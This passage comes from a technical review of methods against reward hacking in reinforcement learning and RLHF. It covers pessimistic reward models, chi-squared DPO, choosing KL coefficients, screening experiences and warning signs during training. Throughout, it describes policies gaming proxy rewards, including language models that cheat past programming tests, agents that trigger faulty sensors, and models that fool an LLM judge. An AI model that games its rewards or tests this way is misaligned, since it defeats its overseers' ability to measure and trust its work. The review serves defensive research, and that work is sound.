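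Similar methods train a policy and a reward model against each other, which tends to be unstable. PET avoids this by using best-of-n sampling. Picking the highest-scoring of the n responses is already the best choice under the current reward model, so only the reward model needs training.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on a standard summarization dataset with models of one billion parameters. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each summary with one written by a person. The supervised model won 25.6% of these comparisons before any reinforcement learning.

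| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

A policy can move far from the reference without reward hacking. The policy in the last row wrote summaries that the reference would almost never write, and they were as good as those of the policy that stayed within 9.2 nats of the reference. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward made the results worse.

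The extra freedom helped little here, since 40.8% is hardly better than 40.2%. It helped more in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3% and the best other method scored 95.0%. The same model graded those reviews and labelled the training data, so the labels contained no systematic error to exploit.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, best-of-n sampling does nearly as well with the pessimistic reward as with any other reward whose picks the data cover. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. It doesn't cover the policy at 114 nats, because picking the best of 64 responses leads to a KL divergence of at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats, from the model that wrote them. The only evidence that PET still works much further away is experimental.

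### Subtracting uncertainty from the scores of N samples

Best-of-N sampling can also serve as the final system, with no further training of the policy. More samples offer more chances of a good answer, but also more chances of a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract an estimate of uncertainty from each score before picking:

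adjusted score = reward score − λ × (prediction error)²

The prediction error comes from a second, smaller network that learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response. This network trains only on typical responses, which the language model wrote for a set of training problems, so its predictions tend to be less accurate on unusual responses. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning reward an agent for finding states with high prediction error, whereas this method penalizes high error.

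Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The smaller network was trained only on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks from other fields. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
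|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The first column shows that severe hacking can occur close to the reference. Picking the best of 512 answers moves the policy at most 5.2 nats from the reference, yet accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell by nine tenths. In the summarization experiment, a policy 114 nats from the reference did well. The models and tasks differ, but a fixed KL limit could block the good policy and still permit the bad one.

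On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This is stronger evidence about the reward model than about the penalty, because the reward model's scores had become misleading on BigBench-Hard.

Familiarity is only loosely related to correctness. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't end with a line giving the final number, as the prompt had asked. On another problem, a short, correct answer with that line rose from 976th to first. So part of the gain may come from picking answers in the expected format, and a wrong answer in that format would get little penalty.

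Versions of the smaller network that predicted the representations more accurately overall gave lower accuracy at N = 512 (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler versions), probably because they also predicted those of unusual responses well. Replacing the reward model's representation with a random network's also reduced accuracy, to at most 74.9%.

### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

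*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to individual tokens during training. Its reward model has a second output that learns to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses. The method treats a token as unsupported if this output gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less.

Training also uses a value network, which estimates the final score from an unfinished response. The method, behavior-supported policy optimization, changes the network's targets:

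- after a supported token, the target is the usual one
- after an unsupported token, the target is a fixed minimum, −15 in the experiments

CQL lowers an action's value more the rarer the action is, whereas this method either keeps a token's usual target or sets it to the minimum. Dai and colleagues prove that if a policy writes only supported tokens, those tokens get exactly the same values as in ordinary training. Training can therefore search for the best supported response without a bias towards common ones.

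They tested whether support predicts reliability by comparing a small reward model's preferences with those of a larger one that stood in for the true reward. Each comparison paired a response from the policy in training with one from the starting model. In three runs, the two reward models agreed on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on only 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Unsupported responses also became more common as ordinary training went on.

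In another experiment, GPT-4o took the place of a human judge. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the starting model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behavior-supported policy optimization | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose throughout for all three. In the experiments that used the larger reward model as the standard, the method also kept improving at KL distances where reward hacking had already begun under an ordinary KL penalty.

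Checking one token at a time can miss unlikely sequences. A run of ten tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 passes the test, although the whole run has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the reward model's training data may contain nothing like it.

### Adding a chi-squared term to preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a response's reward is β times its log-ratio plus a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The policy's probability ratios therefore imply a difference in reward between the two responses, and DPO adjusts the policy to make these differences fit people's choices.

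*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) changes one line of DPO, replacing ln z with z + ln z, where z is a probability ratio. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The method keeps the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula breaks down.

Under KL regularization alone, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. The added term lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For example, suppose the reference produces a hack once in 10,000 responses, and the hack scores one point higher than the other responses. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces the hack 69% of the time under KL alone, but only about once in 1,100 responses with the added term.

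The chi-squared divergence also helps bound a reward model's error. If the model's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is ε, its average error on another policy's responses is at most ε × √(1 + chi-squared divergence). With ε = 0.1 and a divergence of 99, the average error could be as large as 1. A chi-squared penalty can therefore lower the score to allow for its possible error.

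Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers. The table uses their formulas with invented settings, in which two of the answers are rare, each making up 0.05% of the reference's responses. The preference data happen to contain neither, and the learned reward mixes them up.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | KL, β = 0.05 | With chi-squared, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
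| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | ~0% | ~0% |

The KL policy's true reward is 0.02, far below the reference's 0.25, so the policy is reward hacking in the strict sense. With the chi-squared term, the true reward is 0.50. A KL coefficient of 0.15 would also give a fairly good true reward here, 0.47, but in a more complex version of the example no KL coefficient gives comparable results.

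In practice, the advantage depends on how hard one optimizes. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize and had GPT-4o judge its summaries.

| Coefficient | Epochs | Win rate, chi-squared version | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
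| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two are about equal at DPO's usual settings, shown in the first row. Xu and colleagues also found them close in their own summarization test, at 39.2% and 38.8%. The chi-squared version mainly protects against training for too long or with too small a coefficient.

Its theoretical guarantee is that, with enough data, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference covers well. This guarantee does not extend to better policies whose responses the reference rarely produces. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that people's choices follow the true reward apart from random noise.

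### Does conservative training backfire later?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stronger pull towards the reference in offline training led to more hacking in later online training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, using three values of the coefficient that sets this pull. They then trained each model online on GSM8K problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

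To measure damage, they divided the proxy and the accuracy each by its absolute starting value, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled proxy, and summed the positive differences across steps.

| DPO coefficient | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage was 4.7 times as large at the highest coefficient as at the lowest. The paper reports a rank correlation of 1.0 between coefficient and damage, with p < 0.05, but this is based on only three coefficients. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much the damage varies at a single coefficient.

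The measure may have distorted the result. At the lowest coefficient, the difference reached −3 million. The formula would give about that value if the first accuracy measurement were zero, because it would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about 0.00000012, included only to prevent division by zero. An accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. If this happened, nearly every later step of that run would have counted as zero damage, whatever the proxy did. The online phase also had its own distance penalty, proportional to the same coefficient, so the runs differed in more than their offline training.

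Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high coefficient makes the policy's responses less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and into regions where the reward models disagree and are easier to exploit. Their measurements support little of this. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's token choices are, was almost the same for all three models, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in their appendix is meant to support the claim that responses become less varied, but it shows entropy rising with the coefficient. The most conservative model's responses were closer to the reward models' data than the least conservative model's, at a distance of about 0.163 compared with 0.175.

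Disagreement rose with the coefficient, but not in proportion to the damage. Most of the rise came between the first two settings, where damage grew by 12 points. Between the second and third, disagreement barely changed while damage grew by 103 points.

The experiment is a reason to test conservative models again before training them on a new reward, since a coefficient chosen for one phase may not prevent reward hacking in the next. It varied the strength of DPO's regularization toward the reference and did not lower any scores to account for uncertainty, so it does not show that pessimistic scores backfire.

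### Errors that the reward models share

Pessimism depends on some sign that a score is unreliable, such as disagreement between reward models or an unfamiliar response, so it misses errors on which the models are confident and agree. Suppose four reward models give a padded answer 8.1, 8.3, 8.0 and 8.2, and a short, better answer 6.0, 7.0, 5.8 and 6.5. The padded answer leads by 1.8 points on average. If training uses the lowest score for each answer, a common form of pessimism, the lead grows to 2.2 points. Dai and colleagues tested this method and another that subtracts a penalty for disagreement, using four reward models for each. They attribute the remaining hacking to errors the models shared.

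Their own method has a similar limit. Even on supported responses, the small reward model disagreed with the larger one in 24% to 28% of comparisons, and the method leaves those scores unchanged. When they added errors to 15% of the preference labels, every method they tested, including their own, ended with a lower true reward.

PET can't remove mistakes in the preference data. If people regularly chose confident summaries over accurate ones, lowering the scores of confident summaries would increase the prediction error, so training would keep those scores high. The chi-squared version of DPO would learn the same preference from the same pairs.

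Huang and colleagues point out that collecting new preferences during training can reduce overoptimization, although it is expensive. The new labels would correct a reward model that had misjudged an unfamiliar response, but not if the people giving them also favour confident summaries.

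## Setting the coefficient and testing whether any value works

Designers who can label a sample of the reference policy's behaviour can compute a starting value for the coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues derive one for a state-space penalty equal to the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures:

coefficient = σ̃ × √(1 − r²)

Here σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The penalty is lighter when the proxy is better. The procedure has five steps.

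1. Run the reference policy and draw a random sample of the states and actions it visits.
2. Have people score each one by what they actually want.
3. Compute σ̃ and r from the sample and put them into the formula.
4. Train policies with this coefficient and with others around it, using several random seeds for each.
5. Label what the trained policies do, keep the coefficient with the highest true reward, and score the winner again on fresh labels, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

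In the invented garden, σ̃ is 1.98 and r is 0.92, so the formula gives 0.78. If the robot could divide its time freely, then under its best policy it would spend about 4% of its time in the sprinkler and the rest among well-watered plants. That policy's true return would be 7.8, compared with 6.38 for the reference.

Without measuring the true return, designers could confirm that it had risen. By the theorem behind the formula, it has risen if the trained policy's proxy return minus the penalty is higher than the reference's proxy return. In the garden, the two values are 7.4 and 6.46. The check is valid only if the estimate of r is right and the policy visits nothing that the reference never visits.

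### Estimating the correlation

Liu and colleagues suggest computing a confidence interval for r with Fisher's z-transformation and using the lower end to be safe. With 100 labelled pairs and a sample correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. Using 0.46 instead of 0.6 raises the coefficient only from 0.80σ̃ to 0.89σ̃. The interval assumes independent samples, so 100 consecutive steps from one run would provide much less information about r.

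A more serious problem is that the sample may not contain the hack. The reference robot spends 1% of its time in the sprinkler, so 100 independent samples have a 37% chance of missing it. If they do, the sample correlation is exactly 1, because the plants that look watered in the other two situations are watered, and the formula gives a coefficient of zero. Fisher's interval doesn't help, because it shrinks to a point when the sample correlation is 1. Designers can reduce this risk by labelling the states with the highest proxy reward, then weighting each label by how often the reference visits that state.

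### Sweeping around the starting value

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with a range of coefficients in each of their environments. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds for chi-squared penalties in two of these environments, both with σ̃ = 0.05. The state-action penalty is a state-space penalty that also accounts for the agent's action in each state.

| Coefficient | Insulin, action-space (thousands) | Insulin, state-action (thousands) | Gridworld, state-action |
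|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| 0.0005 | −580.7 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | −94.2 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.0025 | −97.1 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.005 | −76.6 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.01 | −84.7 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.025 | −85.6 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 0.05 | −74.8 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

In the insulin simulator, no action-space coefficient beat the reference, including the 14 tested for a KL penalty. The state-action penalty beat it at coefficients from 0.005 to 0.025 but failed at 0.05. This failure is odd because a perfect optimizer under a very heavy penalty would copy the reference and score −72.6. The likely cause is error in the discriminator network that training uses to measure distance. The network estimates how much more often the trained policy visits each state-action pair than the reference does, and a large coefficient magnifies its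 errors along with the penalty.

In the gridworld, a coefficient that is too small gives a true reward of about 0.6, which is worse than the 2.35 achieved with no penalty. Raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.0025 increases the true reward to 9.04. A designer who tried only 0.001 would conclude that the penalty was harmful.

Dividing each coefficient by σ̃ makes the four simulated environments comparable.

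| Environment | State-action coefficients that beat the reference, divided by σ̃ | Best coefficient, divided by σ̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Pandemic | 0.02 to 0.2, and narrowly at 1 | 0.02 |
| Insulin | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gridworld | 0.05 to 1 | 0.2 |

For correlations between 0.1 and 0.9, the formula gives coefficients between 0.44σ̃ and 0.99σ̃, and it gives 0.2σ̃ only at a correlation of 0.98. So the best coefficients were probably lower than the formula's values, which are set to guard against the worst proxy that a given correlation allows. A sweep should therefore extend well below the starting value, to about 0.02σ̃. Coefficients below the formula's value lose the theoretical guarantee and can be less reliable. In the traffic simulator, the results at 0.1σ̃ varied so widely that at least one of the five runs must have hacked the reward.

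Liu and colleagues reran the method with the coefficients the formula gives for nine correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, with less encouraging results. Seven of the nine beat the reference in the traffic simulator, and two clearly did in the pandemic simulator. In the insulin simulator, the coefficients for correlations of 0.6 and above all beat the reference, while those for lower ones mostly failed or barely succeeded.

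In the gridworld, all nine ended with a true reward between 0.1 and 0.8, far below the reference's 5.96. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported about 8 to 8.6 for coefficients in the same range. Differences in how long each group trained the discriminator might explain the gap, but neither paper establishes this. In the traffic simulator, lowering the coefficient by 4% reduced the true reward from −689 to −1,109, below the reference's −1,004. A coefficient that works in one implementation may therefore fail in another, and a single good value in a sweep is weak evidence unless nearby values also do well.

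Laidlaw and colleagues chose their best coefficients using the true reward, which designers can do only to the extent that they can label outcomes. Liu and colleagues' own method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation with the proxy, and they choose that correlation without using the true reward. They compute the lowest true return each trained policy could have under its assumed correlation, then keep the correlation whose policy has the highest minimum. In their published sweeps of nine correlations in the four simulated environments, the correlation chosen this way always gave the highest or second-highest true reward. But each policy's minimum depends on the correlation assumed for it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which minimum to believe when the real correlation is unknown.

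### When no coefficient can work

A sweep of the coefficient can fail because it missed the values that work or because no value works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests for the second possibility by comparing three policies: the reference policy, the intended policy (trained on the true reward) and the hacking policy.

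A policy's penalized score is J − λD, where J is its proxy return, D is its distance from the reference, and λ is the coefficient. The reference's score equals its proxy return because its distance is zero. The intended policy must have the higher score in two comparisons.

- It must beat the reference, so J(intended) − λD(intended) > J(reference). This puts a ceiling on the coefficient: λ < [J(intended) − J(reference)] ÷ D(intended).
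- It must beat the hack, so J(intended) − λD(intended) > J(hack) − λD(hack). If the hack is further from the reference than the intended policy is, this puts a floor under the coefficient: λ > [J(hack) − J(intended)] ÷ [D(hack) − D(intended)].

If the hack is no further away than the intended policy and has the higher proxy return, no positive coefficient can rank it lower.

Suppose the proxy returns are 10 for the reference, 14 for the intended policy and 30 for the hack, and that the intended policy's distance from the reference is 2. If the hack's distance is 5, the coefficient must be above 16/3 (about 5.33) for the intended policy to score higher than the hack, and below 4/2 = 2 for it to score higher than the reference, so no value works. If the hack's distance is 12, the lower bound falls to 16/10 = 1.6, and any value between 1.6 and 2 works.

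| Policy | Proxy return | Distance | Score at λ = 1.8 | Score at λ = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Intended | 14 | 2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Hack at distance 5 | 30 | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| Hack at distance 12 | 30 | 12 | 8.4 | −34.8 |

Together, the two inequalities imply that when the hack has the higher proxy return, a working coefficient exists only if the intended policy gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hack does. The intended policy gains 4 over a distance of 2, or 2 per unit. The hack gains 20, which is 4 per unit at a distance of 5 but 1.67 per unit at a distance of 12.

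Whether any coefficient works also depends on the distance measure. If the distances of 2 and 5 are square roots of chi-squared divergences, the divergences are 4 and 25. When the penalty uses the divergences instead, the intended policy gains 1 per unit of divergence and the hack gains 0.8, so coefficients between 0.76 and 1 work. Designers can therefore use the test to compare penalties before training with any of them.

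Opryshko and colleagues applied it to four gridworlds with ten random seeds each. They trained the reference in a safe version of each gridworld, usually one without the hack. They made the three policies partly random in two ways, by choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated values (softmax) or by acting at random 5% of the time. They then measured occupancy over 1,000 runs. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which some coefficient passed.

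| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato garden | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, 42 of 160 combinations passed. Even if a column showed 100%, a single coefficient might not work for every seed, because each seed has its own floor and ceiling.

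An important limit of the test is that it ranks three fixed policies and trains none with the penalty. Training might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference, though by less than the intended policy does. In the example with no working coefficient, a policy with a proxy return of 12 at a distance of 0.3 would score 10.5 at a coefficient of 5, above the reference's 10 and the hack's 5. A task can also pass the test and still contain a hack that nobody included. The test also needs an intended policy, which Opryshko and colleagues could train because they had the true reward. Other designers could use a demonstration of good behaviour instead, and find the hack with an unpenalized training run.

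### Why the tomato garden gives two answers

The state-action penalty worked well in the tomato garden of Laidlaw and colleagues, but the softmax policies failed the test there on every seed. Differences between the reference policies probably explain most of this. Laidlaw and colleagues used a reference that had already learned from the true reward in the same garden, so it was close to the intended policy and the agent mainly had to remove the reference's random moves. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference from a garden without the bucket, and it transferred imperfectly to the garden with the bucket.

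In the invented example, moving the intended policy from a distance of 2 to 0.5 raises the coefficient's ceiling from 2 to 8 and lowers its floor from 5.33 to 3.56, so any value between 3.56 and 8 works. The success in the first garden is therefore good evidence that training with the penalty can make small improvements to a nearly optimal reference, but it provides little evidence about improving a mediocre one.

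The two gardens also differ in layout, and the papers use different standards. Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether the trained policy beat the reference, while passing the test requires the penalty to favour the policy trained on the true reward.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

The KL penalty on language models has a related limit when an honest answer and a cheat get the same proxy reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that no coefficient then changes the share of cheats among the passing answers to a prompt, because the two kinds of answer keep the relative odds they had under the reference. If the reference solves a programming problem honestly 3% of the time and cheats its way past the tests 1% of the time, a quarter of the best policy's passing answers are cheats at any coefficient. A smaller coefficient only makes both kinds of passing answer more common.

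The proof treats each prompt separately, but real networks share parameters across prompts. Learning to cheat on one problem can therefore change how often the model cheats on another.

### Screening experiences instead of penalizing distance

Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which doesn't penalize distance from a reference. It works with agents that store their experiences and repeatedly learn from them, and it decides which experiences to store. The agent first learns to predict rewards and long-run values from data that contain no hacks. It then handles each new experience as follows.

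1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its current predictions of reward and value, which stay fixed during the comparison.
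4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

In the Box Moving gridworld, for example, the agent should push a box upwards, but pressing one cell yields a spurious 5 points. An agent that learns from those points keeps pressing the cell and moves the box down. The reward predictions come from a version of the gridworld without the bonus, so the predicted reward for this behaviour is lower, and MCVL rejects the experience. MCVL accepted the experience when collecting the bonus didn't interfere with moving the box up.

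The forecast matters because a single update barely changes the policy. In most of the gridworlds, each copy trained for at least 5,000 updates. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies after only one update, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the policy visibly changed, the agent's predictions already favoured the hack.

They tested MCVL in the four gridworlds and in three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one MuJoCo task, a robot arm should reach for a target but can earn 50 extra points by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. The other two reward a four-legged robot and a running half-cheetah for triggering faulty sensors. Ordinary training led to hacking, but in all seven tasks MCVL performed about as well on the true reward as agents trained on it. In the MuJoCo tasks, MCVL also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the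 initial phase, so it kept improving after that point. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

MCVL needs no reference policy, but its hack-free starting data serve a similar purpose. Without such data, MCVL hacked as much as ordinary training in Box Moving, while 300 training steps on them were enough to prevent hacking in every seed. The gridworld data came from safe versions of the environments. In the MuJoCo tasks, random movements sufficed because they were unlikely to trigger the hacks. If the starting data already reward the hack, the predictions will favour it and the check will not block it.

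Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they froze the reward predictions after the initial phase and trained an agent on them with no screening. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, which shows how much the starting data contribute. Screening clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten seeds without screening scored below the worst seed trained on the true reward.

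Two other results limit the evidence for MCVL. In the tomato garden, MCVL worked only when the simulation used for scoring tracked which plants were really watered, and a designer with such a simulation might be able to write a better reward. In Absent Supervisor, displaying ten supervisors instead of one made the screening less consistent, although the change was purely visual.

### Warning signs during training

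A carefully chosen coefficient can still fail later in training, so designers need to keep checking it. The most direct check is to label a sample from each saved checkpoint and stop if true reward falls while proxy reward rises. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses an alarm that triggers when the correlation between true and proxy reward drops more than 0.5 below its expected value.

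That alarm can also go off when the policy is better than the reference. In the invented garden, the best policy under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 earns more true reward than the reference, but the correlation falls from 0.92 under the reference to −0.71 under this policy. The robot has almost stopped visiting dry plants, so nearly all the remaining variation comes from the sprinkler, where the two rewards disagree. The alarm correctly detects the loophole, but it does not show that the policy has become worse.

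Total distance from the reference is easy to monitor, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that it does not show the direction of a change. The survey describes two more specific checks for language models. Evaluator stress tests alter the model's outputs in controlled ways during training to check whether irrelevant features affect the score. The Cluster Separation Index flags responses whose internal representations lie far outside the region the reward model learned from.

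A growing gradient can also be a sign of reward hacking. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model against a language-model judge without regularization, the gradient grew as the model began to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. They caution that this sign could mislead if a hack sits on a broad, flat peak of the proxy reward.

For state-space penalties, designers should check the distance estimate. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator Laidlaw and colleagues used to estimate this distance received too little training to recognize some states that the reference never visits. Training it more halved the time the traffic policy spent in such states. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the discriminator flagged no such states for any policy, which could mean that there were none or that it missed them.

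The share of cheats among all passing answers is easy to misread because it can change even when the share for each problem stays constant. Suppose a model passes an easy problem 50% of the time, always honestly, and a hard one 1% of the time, always by cheating. Cheats make up about 2% of its passing answers. If training brings both pass rates to 100%, that share rises to 50%, although the model still passes the easy problem only honestly and the hard one only by cheating. *Wrong the Same Way* shows that the KL penalty can also cause such a change, so designers should track cheating separately for each problem.

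One run without reward hacking is not enough to approve a coefficient. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the step at which hacking takes over in coding tasks varies substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe, and that the model's initial hacking rate does not determine it. They built a simulator that learns from a few smaller training runs to predict the distribution of this step for a new recipe. They then used it to reorder the same training problems and found orders that allowed training to continue 96.6% longer without hacking.

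### Using two penalties together

Adding a second penalty can make a policy worse. In the summarization experiment of Xu and colleagues, a KL penalty greatly helped a policy trained on an ordinary reward model but hurt one trained on a reward model that was already pessimistic. They attribute the harm to excessive pessimism, since the KL penalty excluded good policies far from the reference.

If designers do combine the two, they need to set the strengths separately. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic score by assuming an adversary that can lower the reward but pays a KL cost for departing from what the reward model believes. If the uncertainty about a score is normally distributed, the result is

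pessimistic score = average score − variance ÷ (2β)

where β sets the adversary's cost. With β = 1, a response with an average score of 5 and a variance of 4 gets 3, while one with the same average and a variance of 0.2 gets 4.9. The paper uses the same β for the KL penalty on the policy, for simplicity, but notes that the two need not be equal. Sharing one value has an awkward effect, because raising β strengthens the KL penalty while weakening the pessimism.

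Ackermann and colleagues compared several methods on a dataset of instructions, tuning the strength of each. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate against the dataset's reference answers was 44.2% with no regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 49.2% with a KL penalty whose reference was periodically reset. Penalizing the size of the gradient, without a KL penalty, raised it to 59.2%. Resets helped slightly at only one of the three model sizes. They did not test gradient and KL penalties together in this comparison.

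The feasibility test suggests that a second penalty should help when it is much larger for the hack than for the intended policy. Suppose that, in the example where the hack's distance is 5 and no coefficient works, the hack also does lasting damage. An outcome-space penalty measures 10 units of damage for the hack and none for the other two policies. With a coefficient of 1 on distance and 2 on damage, the intended policy scores 12, the reference 10 and the hack 5. If the hack did no lasting damage, the second penalty would be zero for all three policies and would not help.
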